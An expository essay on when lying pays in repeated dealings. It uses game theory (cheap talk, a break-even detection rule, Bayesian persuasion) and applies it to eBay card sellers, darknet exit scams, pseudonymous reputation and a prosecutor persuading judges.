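# When Lying Pays in Repeated Dealings: Reputation, Detection and Anticipation

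## How to calculate whether a lie pays

Someone who lies to people they deal with repeatedly can gain at first but later lose their trust. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to weigh the gain against the loss. The problem arises in online markets, politics, financial advice and wartime intelligence. Biologists have found a version of it in a bird that gives false alarms, and researchers have recently observed how language models handle it in repeated games.

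In the simplest case, a single inequality compares what the liar gains by lying with what they stand to lose, given the chance that somebody finds out. Deriving it requires some terms and one result about people who meet only once.

### Lies and deception

In the standard model, a sender who knows something speaks to a receiver, who then acts. What the sender knows is called the "state", for instance whether a used car runs well. Her message is "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and cannot be verified when she sends it. A dealer's claim that a car runs well is cheap talk, but a twelve-month warranty is not, because it binds the dealer to pay for repairs.

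The economist Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deceiving, which people conflate in everyday speech. He defines a lie as a statement that the sender believes is false, given the ordinary meaning of the words. Identifying a lie only requires comparing the words with the speaker's beliefs, without considering her motives or the listener's reaction. Many philosophers also require an intention to deceive. To support leaving out that requirement, Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who gave people eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether she meant to mislead. All three affected what people called a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

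Deception means making the listener believe something the sender knows to be wrong, by a lie or by other means. Sobel makes this exact. A message deceives if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. More precisely, the receiver's beliefs after the deceptive message are a blend of the beliefs he would have held after the other message and beliefs that give the true state zero probability.

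People can lie without deceiving anyone, and they can deceive without lying. Letters of recommendation contain lies because they overstate, but a reader who knows by how much can discount them and still get an accurate picture of the candidate. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) illustrates deception without a lie with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. A defeated general, Cao Cao, must flee by an easy road or an awful one. His pursuer waits in ambush on the awful road and lights campfires there, truthfully revealing where he is. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick, takes the awful road, and runs into the ambush.

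### What a rational receiver believes

A receiver who knows how a sender tends to talk can work out how much her words are worth. Suppose a lot holds 60 cars, half of them good. The dealer calls every good car good, and she also calls a third of the bad ones good. She therefore praises 40 cars, of which 30 deserve it, and a buyer who hears "good" should put the chance at 75%. Bayes' rule is the general form of this sum:

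P(good car | "good") = P("good" | good car) × P(good car) ÷ P("good") = (1 × 0.5) ÷ (1 × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.5) = 0.75

The vertical bar means "given". The rule takes the receiver's belief before the message, here 50%, and adjusts it by how much more likely the message is when the car is good than when it isn't.

This buyer is right on average, because he expects one praised car in four to be bad and one in four is. The dealer still deceives him each time she praises a bad car, since calling it "bad" would have told him the truth. In Sobel's terms, a sender can deceive a receiver who reasons perfectly, as long as the sender knows something the receiver does not.

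A dealer who picks at random which bad cars to praise, with fixed probabilities, plays what game theorists call a mixed strategy. The buyer's sum would come out the same if every dealer were consistent, with two thirds of them always honest and one third calling everything good. A dealer's hidden character or aims are her type. Her reputation is the probability that the receiver assigns to her being an honest type, given her record. It starts at two thirds here. It drops to zero if a car she praised proves bad, and rises to one if she ever calls a car bad, because only honest dealers do that. (Receivers who are unsure whether a sender is a friend or an enemy face a harder version of this problem.)

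The last term is equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy and the beliefs fit what the players actually do. Equilibrium is a strong assumption because, as Crawford points out, it requires that each person chooses sensibly and that people's beliefs about one another already match.

### A single encounter

In a simple game, a sender hides a coin in one hand and says "left" or "right". The receiver guesses where it is, and the loser pays the winner one dollar. If the receiver believed her, she would lie and win every time, so he shouldn't believe her. If he always picked the opposite hand, she would win by telling the truth. Any link between her words and the coin's location helps him at her expense, so she does best to make her words unrelated to where the coin is. Crawford gives this argument for all games in which one side's gain is the other's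 loss. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing from the sender's words and guesses as though he hadn't heard them.

Game theorists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. The sender has no reason to be truthful if the receiver ignores her, and he has no reason to listen if she isn't truthful. She may well lie half the time, but her lies gain her nothing and deceive nobody, because her messages don't change his beliefs.

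A dealer who sells one car to a passing stranger is in much the same position, though she wishes him no harm. She wants the sale whatever the state of the car. If "it runs well" persuaded strangers to buy, she would say it of every car, and strangers would learn nothing from it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course on game theory, lists this case alongside that of strictly opposed interests. He adds that the result for opposed interests is guaranteed only when one party's gain equals the other's loss. It may fail if the two parties merely rank the outcomes in reverse order.

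In many dealings, the parties' interests conflict only in part. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) supplied the basic theory for these cases. Suppose a roofer knows what fraction of a roof needs replacing and would like the owner to replace 0.05 more than that. If the owner took exact figures at face value, the roofer would add 0.05 to every figure, and the owner would expect this. Exact reports therefore cannot last, but rough ones can. In every equilibrium of the model, the sender (here, the roofer) reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

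If every fraction is equally likely and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants, the most informative equilibrium divides the roofer's reports into three intervals: below 2/15, from 2/15 to 7/15, and above 7/15. The owner replaces the fraction at the midpoint of the interval she reports. When the true fraction lies on a boundary, the midpoints on either side are equally far from what the roofer wants, so she has no reason to shade her report. The intervals widen towards the top, where an exaggerating roofer would want to place her claims. As her bias shrinks, more intervals become possible; once it reaches 0.25, only babbling remains. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects some incorrect statements in the 1982 paper's proof, but the theorem still holds.

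As theory predicts, people in laboratory experiments convey less information when their interests diverge, but they still convey more than it predicts and are more truthful and trusting. Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, suspected that the artificial choice of messages in most experiments might partly explain this, but found the same pattern when people wrote in ordinary language. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, showed that a lie that carries no direct penalty can also succeed against an opponent when some players reason imperfectly. The claim that a one-off lie gains nothing is best read as a benchmark for receivers who reason carefully.

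### The break-even rule

Suppose the dealer and the buyer now meet every month. Game theorists call a single encounter the stage game, and repeating it lets the buyer base his trust on the dealer's record. He believes her until he catches her in a lie, and then he never buys from her again. Her word can now carry information, and a lie can now earn her something because he believes it.

Four quantities decide whether it is worth telling:

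- h is what a trusted sender earns each period, over and above what she would earn without trust.
- g is what a lie adds to that, once.
- q, the detection probability, is the chance that the receiver finds out a given lie. He does so before the next period, and he never accuses an honest sender by mistake.
- δ, the discount factor, is what a payoff one period later is worth now, between 0 and 1.

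Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list impatience, inflation and death among the reasons to discount future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, also accounts for the chance that the relationship ends for reasons unrelated to lying. A dealer who doesn't mind waiting, but whose buyer has a 10% chance of moving away each month, has a δ of 0.9.

A player's continuation value is the discounted sum of everything she expects to earn from the next period on. For an honest and trusted sender it is δh + δ²h + δ³h and so on, which adds up to δh/(1−δ). Her prospects under the two plans are then:

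- honesty throughout: h + δh/(1−δ)
- one lie now, honesty afterwards: h + g + (1−q) × δh/(1−δ)

The liar collects g, and she keeps her future only with probability 1−q. Subtracting one line from the other gives the rule. Lying does not pay if

g ≤ qδh/(1−δ)

On the right is the expected loss, the chance of detection times the value of the trade that detection would end.

Suppose honest trade brings in 10 a month and a lie would add 50. At δ = 0.9, future honest trade is worth 0.9 × 10 ÷ 0.1 = 90, so a detection chance of 50/90, or about 0.56, is enough to deter the lie. At δ = 0.95, future honest trade is worth 190, and a detection chance of about 0.26 is enough.

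| δ | Value of future trade | Detection chance that deters a lie worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | none is high enough |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 0.05 |

If δ reflects only the chance that the relationship survives, δ/(1−δ) is the number of further periods the sender can expect, which is nine when δ is 0.9 and nineteen when δ is 0.95. The lie in the example is worth five months of honest income, so it does not pay if the detection chance multiplied by the expected number of further months is at least five.

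The decision depends on g and h only through their ratio, so a large firm and a small one face the same choice if both scale together. With g = 50 and δ = 0.9, if h falls from 10 to 5, the whole future is worth 45, less than the gain from lying, so even certain exposure would not keep the sender honest. Halving q halves the largest lie that the threat of exposure can deter. Patience has a steeper effect, since raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 more than doubles what the sender has to lose, and raising it to 0.99 multiplies that by about five again. With g = 50 and h = 10, even certain exposure would not deter the lie if δ were below 5/6.

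Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, asks how discounting, monitoring and the stage game jointly determine whether cooperation survives. The question is hard in general, but here the three factors are multiplied together, so more of one can make up for less of another. A long relationship can therefore stay honest even when monitoring is quite weak.

The rule works only if nobody knows in advance when the relationship will end. In a known last period, the sender has no future dealings to lose, so any lie that brings a gain is worth telling, and a rational receiver stops listening. The sender then has no trust to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

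The same break-even point applies to a dealer who plans to lie repeatedly. A lie that goes unnoticed leaves her with the same clean record and the same future, so if the first lie didn't pay, the second won't either. Lying every month until caught is worth (h+g)/(1−δ(1−q)), which exceeds the value of honesty, h/(1−δ), exactly when a single lie does. At δ = 0.9 and q = 0.6, honesty is worth 100, a single lie followed by honesty 96, and constant lying about 94. At q = 0.5 the order reverses, with honesty still worth 100, a single lie 105, and constant lying about 109.

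The general result is called the one-stage-deviation principle. *Handout*, a set of teaching notes on repeated games, sketches the proof for games of limited length, and the idea carries over easily. The last lie in any plan with several lies is a single lie followed by honesty, so if such lies don't benefit the sender, removing it leaves her no worse off. The next-to-last lie is now the last, and she can remove it too, until none remain. In games without an end, discounting makes very distant lies worth almost nothing, so they cannot make a plan worthwhile if it wouldn't be without them.

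The rule establishes when honesty can last, but people may not achieve it, because babbling every month is also an equilibrium. Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, ran a repeated cheap-talk experiment in which honest reporting could be an equilibrium. Their subjects mostly ended up closer to babbling because they had trouble agreeing on how to split the gains from sharing information.

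### What the rule takes as given

The rule treats g, q and the punishment as fixed, and the cases ahead relax these assumptions one at a time.

The figure for g assumes that the receiver believes the sender. If he expects some lies, he will discount what he hears, so she will gain less from lying and may gain less from honesty too. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studied senders for whom misreporting has a downside, such as a penalty after a random audit. In his model, nearly all of them exaggerate anyway and receivers adjust for it, so a sender who told the plain truth would look worse than she is. The rule also assumes that every encounter has the same stakes. A sender who expects a higher-stakes encounter later may prefer to stay honest until then.

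The chance of detection also depends on which lies the liar chooses to tell. Deniable lies are attractive because later facts cannot distinguish them from an honest mistake or bad luck. If q falls to 0.05 in the example with δ = 0.9, the threat of lost trade deters only lies worth 4.5 or less. The receiver could punish every bad outcome, but he would then punish honest senders as well.

Finally, the rule assumes that the receiver carries out the punishment. He can keep it up because babbling is an equilibrium of each encounter, so neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But both would usually do better by agreeing to start again, and a sender who expects this has less to fear from exposure. If the buyer forgives after five months, then at δ = 0.9 exposure costs the dealer about 37 instead of 90, and a lie worth 50 pays even if the buyer is certain to discover it. A seller who can return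 under a new name may escape the punishment without being forgiven.

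## Online sellers who can leave or change their names

Online buyers usually pay before they can inspect the goods, so they rely on the seller's description and on what earlier buyers wrote about her. The auction site eBay was a good place for economists to study how well this works. After each sale, the buyer and seller could leave feedback on each other. eBay showed a score beside every user's name, which was the number of trading partners who had praised her minus the number who had complained.

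### Claims about baseball cards

Jin and Kato (2005), in *Price, Quality and Reputation*, compared what sellers claimed with what buyers received. They chose baseball cards because a card's value depends heavily on its condition. Professional firms grade condition on a ten-point scale for between $6 and $20, but many sellers skipped this and announced a grade themselves. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a professional grade of 10 sold for $1,450 on average, while ungraded copies that sellers called 10s sold for about $94. A seller who believed she owned a 10 would have paid for the grading, so these claims were probably insincere.

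Buyers still paid more for cards with high claimed grades. Jin and Kato followed 1,124 auctions over seven months, 372 of them for ungraded cards, and adjusted for differences in the card, the seller's rating and the terms of the auction. They report that a claimed 9 raised the price by 33% over a claim below 9, and a claimed 10 by 51%. These figures are differences in log price, so the actual premiums were about 40% and 67%.

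The following winter, the researchers bought cards themselves. Each week they bid on the ungraded card with the boldest claim and on one from the middle of the range, which included some cards whose sellers made no claim. They sent the cards that arrived to a grading firm.

| | Boldest claims | Middling claims or none |
|---|---|---|
| Cards bought | 53 | 47 |
| Average grade claimed | 9.2 | 8.4 |
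| Average grade of genuine cards | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Never delivered | 3 | 1 |
| Counterfeit | 6 | 1 |

Sellers promised at least a 9 for 47 of the 53 cards with the boldest claims. Only one of the 53 received a 9, and none received a 10. The fraud rates, 17% against 4%, are rough because they rest on only 11 cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Exaggerating a card's condition is hard to catch. The buyer would have to pay to have the card graded, and the seller could still say she had misjudged it. Feedback seldom mentioned quality. When the chance of detection is close to zero, exaggerating is worthwhile even for a small premium, however long the seller plans to stay in business. But buyers notice when nothing arrives, and an expert who examines a counterfeit will recognize it, so outright fraud pays mainly for sellers who won't need their names much longer. Consistent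 with this, sellers with higher ratings were less likely to commit fraud, but the genuine cards they sent were no better than other sellers'.

Sellers with high scores held back from bold claims. Those who claimed a 9 or 10 had average scores of about 300, against 700 or more for the rest. Yet an unknown seller who claimed a 9 would probably make more from a single sale than a reputable one who didn't. Jin and Kato suggest that established sellers held back because they expected to sell much more under the same name, perhaps in categories where buyers were more careful, and did not want to risk those sales. Some may simply have disliked cheating.

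### What a bad rating costs

The break-even rule assumes that a seller loses all her trade once a buyer catches her, but eBay's buyers punished sellers less severely. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied the histories of a panel of eBay sellers and found that a typical seller's weekly sales grew by 5% before her first negative rating and shrank by 8% afterwards. If both rates held for ten weeks, a seller with a negative rating would have about a quarter of the sales she would otherwise have had.

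Later complaints did much less damage than the first, and they arrived 25% faster. Under the rule, they may have come faster because a seller whose sales are shrinking has less future trade to protect, so a lie that was unprofitable before may now be profitable. But buyers may also complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint, or the seller may have run into trouble unrelated to honesty.

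Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured the value of a good name more directly in *The value of reputation on eBay*. They had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his own name and some under new names that he also ran. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots sold under his own name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price. For a seller with $1,000 of sales a month, that is $81 a month. If a new name sold as often as the old one and took six months to catch up on price, abandoning the old name would cost that seller less than $490, about half of one month's sales.

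That estimate may be too low, because a seller with a new name may sell less often. In Jin and Kato's auctions, a higher score made a sale more likely but had no clear effect on the price of the cards that sold.

### Sellers who plan to leave

One seller who never delivered a card to Jin and Kato had first completed seven auctions and collected good ratings. He then waited more than three weeks, until eBay's records no longer showed what he had sold. He held his next 27 auctions within a week, committed fraud in 25 of them, and abandoned the account.

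A seller who is about to leave is in her last period, but only she knows it, so buyers go on trusting her.

She doesn't have to be in her last month for this to matter. At δ = 0.9, with honest trade worth 10 a month, a seller who will trade for another seven months has about 47 left to lose. A single chance to lie for 50 is then worth taking even if the buyer is certain to find out. With eight months left she has about 51 to lose, and the lie no longer pays. (If she expects a better chance later, she may do better to wait for it.)

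Darknet markets, anonymous websites where people sell mostly illegal drugs for cryptocurrency, are larger examples. A cheated buyer can hardly go to court, yet most sellers still seem to deliver. In *Scamming and the Reputation of Drug Dealers on Darknet Markets*, Espinosa analysed every offer on the Hansa market on one day in March 2017. For three types of drug, he estimated that a randomly chosen seller would send the goods with an average probability of over 83%.

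The people who run a market can cheat on a larger scale than any seller. Evolution, one of the two most popular darknet markets of 2014 and 2015, attracted users by promising less fraud. The site held each buyer's payment in escrow until the administrators approved the transaction. In March 2015 the administrators closed the site and disappeared with an estimated $34 million in bitcoin. Motherboard reported that they were able to take the money because of the same escrow system that had won users' trust.

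The temptation to steal the money held in escrow depends on a market's prospects. Suppose a market's owners keep 5% of each month's sales as commission and hold half a month's sales in escrow. Taking the escrow would bring them as much as ten months of commission, but everybody would notice, and they would lose all future commission. If the police have a 5% chance of closing the market each month, the owners can expect 19 more months of commission, so they do better to stay. If the chance rises to 10%, they can expect only nine more months, so they do better to take the money.

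TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, gave a similar explanation when the Abacus market went offline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, the police had recently taken down the previous market leader, Archetyp, and TRM Labs thought Abacus's administrator had probably decided to leave before the same happened to him. The biggest markets attract the most police attention, so success can shorten a market's expected life while increasing the money it holds in escrow. The administrator had blamed the site's problems on a cyberattack and an influx of users from Archetyp. That may have been a lie to buy time, but it was also possible that the police had seized the site.

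### New names

A seller doesn't have to stop trading to escape her record if she can open a new account. Suppose that buyers will not deal with a new name for three months and then trust it fully. With honest trade worth 10 a month, exposure costs her 9 + 8.1 + 7.29, or about 24, instead of 90. A lie worth 50 therefore pays even when detection is certain. If she can escape her record after k months, the most she can lose is

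δh(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

This is also what she would lose if buyers forgave her after k months, except that she doesn't have to ask them.

A seller can also lie repeatedly by changing her name. If she lies in one month, sits out the next three and starts again under another name, she earns 60 every four months. Those earnings are worth about 174 today, compared with 100 for permanent honesty.

Buyers can respond by making new sellers wait longer. In this example, eight months is enough to deter the lie. But buyers cannot tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so both have to wait. The honest newcomer would have a future worth 43 instead of 100.

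*Dealing with Uncertainty*, a study of sellers on Evolution and its rival Agora, concludes that shutting out a dishonest seller is unlikely to work well on darknet markets, because she can always come back under a new pseudonym. Shutting sellers out should be a stronger punishment in markets where people know who they are.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked whether a community can avoid treating newcomers badly when people can change their names freely. In their model, members of a large population play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs each period. In this game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can do better by cheating. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each period, a fixed share of the members leave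 and newcomers replace them.

Everyone can see the record attached to a name. When names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by refusing to cooperate with anyone who wrongly cheated in the previous period. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer, and everyone will cooperate with him again.

The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. This would deter a selfish player, but one malicious player, or one who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody. In a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every period.

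A more robust arrangement requires "dues" from newcomers. When a newcomer meets an established player in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats him. A newcomer who accepts this for one period then counts as established.

Suppose one player in ten leaves each period, and mistakes are rare. An established player who cheats when he shouldn't gains 1 today. If he is still around next period, he has to return as a newcomer, and he loses 2 whenever an established player collects dues from him. He also gives up the chance to collect dues himself. Established players have to collect dues in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers for these losses to cancel his gain. The population's total payoff is then about 95% of what full cooperation would bring.

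Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than one with dues when the population is large and mistakes happen. Newcomers must be worse off than established players on average, or people would cheat and start again under a new name. Dues are the most efficient way to create this difference. With dues, the newcomer is 2 worse off and the established player is 1 better off, so the pair loses only 1 in total. If both refused to cooperate instead, each would be 1 worse off, so the pair would lose 2. Limiting newcomers to small trades until they build a reputation is less efficient than dues for the same reason.

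In practice, dues take various forms. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and the 8.1% gap in the postcard experiment is roughly what one would expect if they do. Friedman and Resnick also mention that when people swap cards for the game *Magic* by post, the person without a reputation sends his cards first.

Dues deter a cheat only if they are large compared with what she can later steal. eBay's score gave every transaction equal weight and counted purchases as well as sales, so a seller could build up a good score for little money and then use it to sell expensive goods. The fraudulent card seller needed only seven completed auctions.

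An entry fee could replace the dues. In the example with a three-month wait, a fee of about 29 for each new name would make a lie worth 50 unprofitable. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people with little money.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and signs her new pseudonym without seeing it, as one might sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other members can then trust newcomers who show a certificate and distrust everyone else. A cheat cannot get a second certificate, yet nobody learns the real name behind her pseudonym. eBay later used a more conventional method, letting sellers have a third-party company verify their identities.

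A certificate doesn't help against a seller who plans to leave for good. Friedman and Resnick leave this case out of their model, where players do not know in advance when they will exit. They cite work by the economist Tadelis, who showed that people may stay honest until the end if they can privately sell their names when they go. If a clean name would fetch 60 next month, it is worth 54 today at δ = 0.9. A departing seller would then lose more than the 50 she could gain from a lie that was certain to come out.

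### Missing complaints and false praise

On a large site, a seller rarely meets the same buyer twice, so a lie hurts her future sales only if the buyer who discovers it tells others. Jin and Kato cite an estimate that one party left feedback on the other in about 52% of eBay transactions. If cheated buyers left feedback at that rate, a lie that every buyer discovered would reach the seller's record only about 52% of the time. At δ = 0.9, deterring a lie worth 50 requires a 56% chance that it reaches the record, so the lie would pay.

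Cheated buyers probably have more reason than other buyers to leave feedback, but they may worry about what the seller will write in return. Friedman and Resnick suspect that this worry is why eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had to urge users to post negative comments when sellers deserved them.

In 2008 eBay made it easier for buyers to report bad experiences. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) treated the change as a natural experiment on how sellers behave when buyers can complain more easily. They measured sellers' behavior with a separate set of detailed ratings that eBay had not changed, and they argued from their data that buyers kept using these in the same way. Comparing ordinary feedback before and after could have been misleading, because buyers were now freer to complain and ratings might have fallen even if sellers were behaving better.

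Klein and colleagues note a precedent from outside online markets, Jin and Leslie's 2003 finding that restaurants improved their hygiene when they had to display hygiene grades in their windows.

A seller can also corrupt the record by adding praise. Jin and Kato point out that an eBay user could open several accounts and leave positive feedback from one to another. Collecting a thousand ratings this way would be slow, but a cheat could easily collect enough to look like an honest beginner. Paying strangers for reviews serves the same purpose without requiring her to run several accounts.

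False praise weakens deterrence in two ways. First, it makes a new name cheaper to establish. If a seller can buy a convincing record next month for 5, exposure costs her only 4.5 in present value, compared with 24 if she has to wait three months.

When dishonest sellers buy good records, a good record also becomes less informative. Suppose half of all sellers are honest and have good records, the other half are dishonest, and one dishonest seller in five buys a good record. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who sees a good record should put the chance that the seller is honest at 83%. If four dishonest sellers in five buy one, he should put it at 56%. He will then pay less to sellers with good records, so honest sellers have less reason to protect theirs.

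Some honest sellers also buy a reputation. In a 2004 version of their study, Cabral and Hortacsu noted that users could build up favourable feedback through purchases before they began to sell. In their model, better sellers gain more from doing this, and the eBay data were broadly consistent with that prediction. A seller who expects years of honest trade can afford to spend more on a good start than one who expects to lose her name within weeks. This reasoning applies to ratings that take time and money to earn, but is much weaker for fake reviews that cost almost nothing.

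### Telling a cheat from a failed business

In Cabral and Hortacsu's data, sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Sellers who had decided to cheat their last customers before leaving would produce this pattern, but so would an honest seller who shipped late for a month because her supplier failed to deliver, and then gave up. The complaints may also have driven some sellers out by ruining their sales. Researchers who have only the feedback cannot easily separate these cases, because a buyer who never received his parcel usually doesn't know why.

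A seller who stops using an account may be trading under another name the next day, and eBay linked a person's accounts only if she asked it to. Counts of departures therefore include people who never stopped selling, and some apparent newcomers have long selling histories.

The grades in the card experiment have a similar weakness as evidence of lying. Even sellers who made modest claims overstated the condition of their genuine cards by about one grade on average. Some of this may have been due to honest optimism or stricter grading than they expected. Sellers who made the boldest claims overstated by about 1.8 grades. The difference between the groups is better evidence of dishonesty than either figure alone.

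Timing sometimes shows whether a seller cheated or had bad luck. Jin and Kato describe a fraudulent seller who made seven smooth deliveries, paused until the records of them had vanished and then committed 25 frauds in a week, which is very hard to explain as bad luck. If he had spread the same frauds over several months and apologised for postal delays, he would have looked much more like a man whose business was failing.

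## A persuader with a record to protect

A seller who can leave or change her name puts only part of her future at risk when she lies. A prosecutor or a ministry's adviser usually keeps her name for years, and the people she speaks to know what she wants and can look up what she said before. The threat of losing their trust can keep such a persuader honest. But complete honesty seldom suits her best, and she may hope that a good record will let her get away with some lying.

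### The prosecutor's best policy

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if he thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without more information he acquits everyone. If the prosecutor always tells the truth, the judge convicts 30 defendants in 100.

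She can double that number. Suppose she calls all 30 guilty defendants guilty, and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who hears "guilty" then puts the chance of guilt at exactly one half, which is enough for him to convict. He convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although he knows her policy and that half of those he convicts are innocent. If she accused any more of the innocent, the chance would fall below one half and he would stop convicting.

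The judge gains nothing from this policy, because he reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if he acquitted everybody.

The policy works only if the prosecutor must follow it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, she chooses how to investigate and must report whatever the investigation finds, so she can order a test that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. A prosecutor who already knew who was guilty and could say anything would call all 100 defendants guilty, so the judge would ignore her.

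### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose this unbound prosecutor tries one case after another, each before a new judge. The judges have no lie detector, but the truth comes out after every verdict, and all later judges can read the full record. Each conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor.

Complete honesty can last if the persuader is patient enough. In terms of the break-even rule, a lie gains her 1, trust is worth 0.3 per trial, and detection is certain. Lying does not pay if 1 ≤ 0.3δ/(1−δ), which holds when δ is at least 0.77.

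The more profitable policy is harder to sustain. When the judges learn that an innocent defendant went to prison, they can't tell whether the prosecutor was following her policy, which sends three in seven innocent defendants to prison, or had abandoned it. If they ignore the lie, she will lie about every innocent defendant.

If they instead counted her lies and stopped believing her only if she exceeded a quota, she would use up the quota as fast as she could. A judge who saw from the record that she had lies left in her quota would know that she was about to say "guilty" whatever the truth, so he would ignore her.

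Judges will therefore believe a prosecutor who sometimes lies only if each expects the others to punish her for every lie, including those the policy allows. The punishment must lower her payoff by exactly 1, because she will mix lies with truth only if she is indifferent between them. If the punishment were smaller, she would always lie about the innocent, and if it were larger, she never would.

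Suppose the judges ignore her for a while after each wrongful conviction and then trust her again. If she hardly discounts the future, they need to ignore her for 3⅓ trials on average, because each trial is worth 0.3 convictions to her. While they trust her, she lies in 30% of trials, so a period of trust also lasts 3⅓ trials on average. In that time she wins an average of two convictions, one of a guilty defendant and one of an innocent one. Over the full cycle of 6⅔ trials, her conviction rate is therefore 30%, the same as if she had always been honest.

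| | Defendants convicted | Innocent people among the convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges always ignore her | 0% | none | 70% |
| Honesty | 30% | none | 100% |
| Binding policy | 60% | half | 70% |
| Lies followed by periods of disbelief | 30% | half | 70% |

No cleverer schedule of punishments would raise the sender's equilibrium payoff above what honesty would bring. Best and Quigley (2016) give a simple argument for this in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*. Whenever the sender chooses at random between the truth and a lie, she must be indifferent between them, so she would lose nothing if she happened to tell the truth every time. But she would then earn no more than an honest sender.

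The general result goes back to Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin's 1990 work on patient players who face a succession of short-lived opponents. In *Persuasion for the Long Run*, a later version of their paper, Best and Quigley (2017) use it to calculate the most that a patient persuader can earn. They take her payoff from the least profitable message she ever sends in each state of the world, then average these payoffs, weighted by the probability of each state. The prosecutor gets 1 when the defendant is guilty. When he is innocent, she sometimes says so and gets 0, so the average is 0.3, and her occasional lies do not raise it.

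This does not rule out every kind of vagueness. Suppose a school tells employers only whether a pupil passed, and passes everybody with at least 40 marks. Employers might prefer to know the marks, but anyone who sees them later can check whether the school kept to its rule. Best and Quigley show that a long relationship can fully replace a binding promise only if the sender's best policy is of this kind, with one message for each state, and if the later evidence is free of noise. (With noisy evidence, receivers also punish honest senders, which matters a good deal for market advisers.)

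### A coin under a cup

Nobody can check how the prosecutor made a random choice. Best and Quigley's first remedy is to make the choice visible afterwards. The sender shakes a coin in a cup and peeks at it before she speaks, and others see the coin later.

The prosecutor would do better with seven cards than with a coin. Before each trial she draws one, looks at it and leaves it face down on the table. Three of the cards are marked, and she calls an innocent defendant guilty only if she has drawn a marked one. The judge can't see the card, so when she calls a defendant guilty, there is still a fifty-fifty chance from his point of view that she is right, and he convicts. After the verdict he turns the card over and records it.

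Later judges can now tell a permitted lie from a breach. If the prosecutor calls an innocent defendant guilty without a marked card, no judge believes her again. She has no reason to lie this way if δ is at least 0.625, so the judges never punish her and she keeps her 60%. She needs less patience than an honest prosecutor because she has more to lose.

Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, objects that this remedy assumes part of what it is meant to provide. A prosecutor who has lied without a marked card would rather not reveal her card, so something has to force her to. In Best and Quigley's version, the cup stays on the table and the receiver lifts it. For dealings at a distance, they suggest a cryptographic commitment scheme, which lets someone fix a secret value now and reveal it later, but not change it.

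Their second remedy is to tell receivers less. A "review aggregator" publishes only whether a sender's current rating is good or bad. A good rating lasts for a long run of encounters, and then the aggregator counts the complaints. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed period and receivers ignore the sender.

Such a body might review the prosecutor every 100 trials and allow her slightly fewer than 30 wrongful convictions. She would lie about every innocent defendant until her quota ran out, after about 43 trials, and be honest for the rest of the 100. A judge who knew where she was in this cycle would ignore her while she was lying, but one who knew only that her rating was good would have to go by the average over all 100 trials. Slightly more than half of the people she called guilty over that period would be guilty.

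The full public record is therefore worse for the persuader than a crude summary of it. *Persuasion for the long run*, the version that Best and Quigley published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, goes further and shows that, with suitable summary statistics, a persuader can sustain any pattern of communication she prefers to one-off cheap talk, without punishments reducing her payoff.

The first 43 judges do badly under this arrangement, and the judges as a group gain almost nothing. But an aggregator set to require nearly complete honesty does help receivers, because a long run of encounters averages out the noise that would otherwise count against honest senders.

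Best and Quigley see something like this in a 2002 rule that required American brokerages to disclose how their recommendations were split among "buy", "hold" and "sell". They cite studies finding that "buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 42% when the rule took effect, and that prices responded more strongly to the remaining ones. Both changes fit the theory, though brokers may have had other reasons to recommend fewer shares that year.

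A persuader who speaks to many people at once may need no device. If a chief prosecutor had 1,000 cases before 1,000 judges on the same morning, under her policy she would call about 600 defendants guilty. If she called 900 guilty, the judges could compare notes afterwards and see that she had broken the policy, but none of them could tell beforehand whether his own defendant was one of the 300 or so she was lying about.

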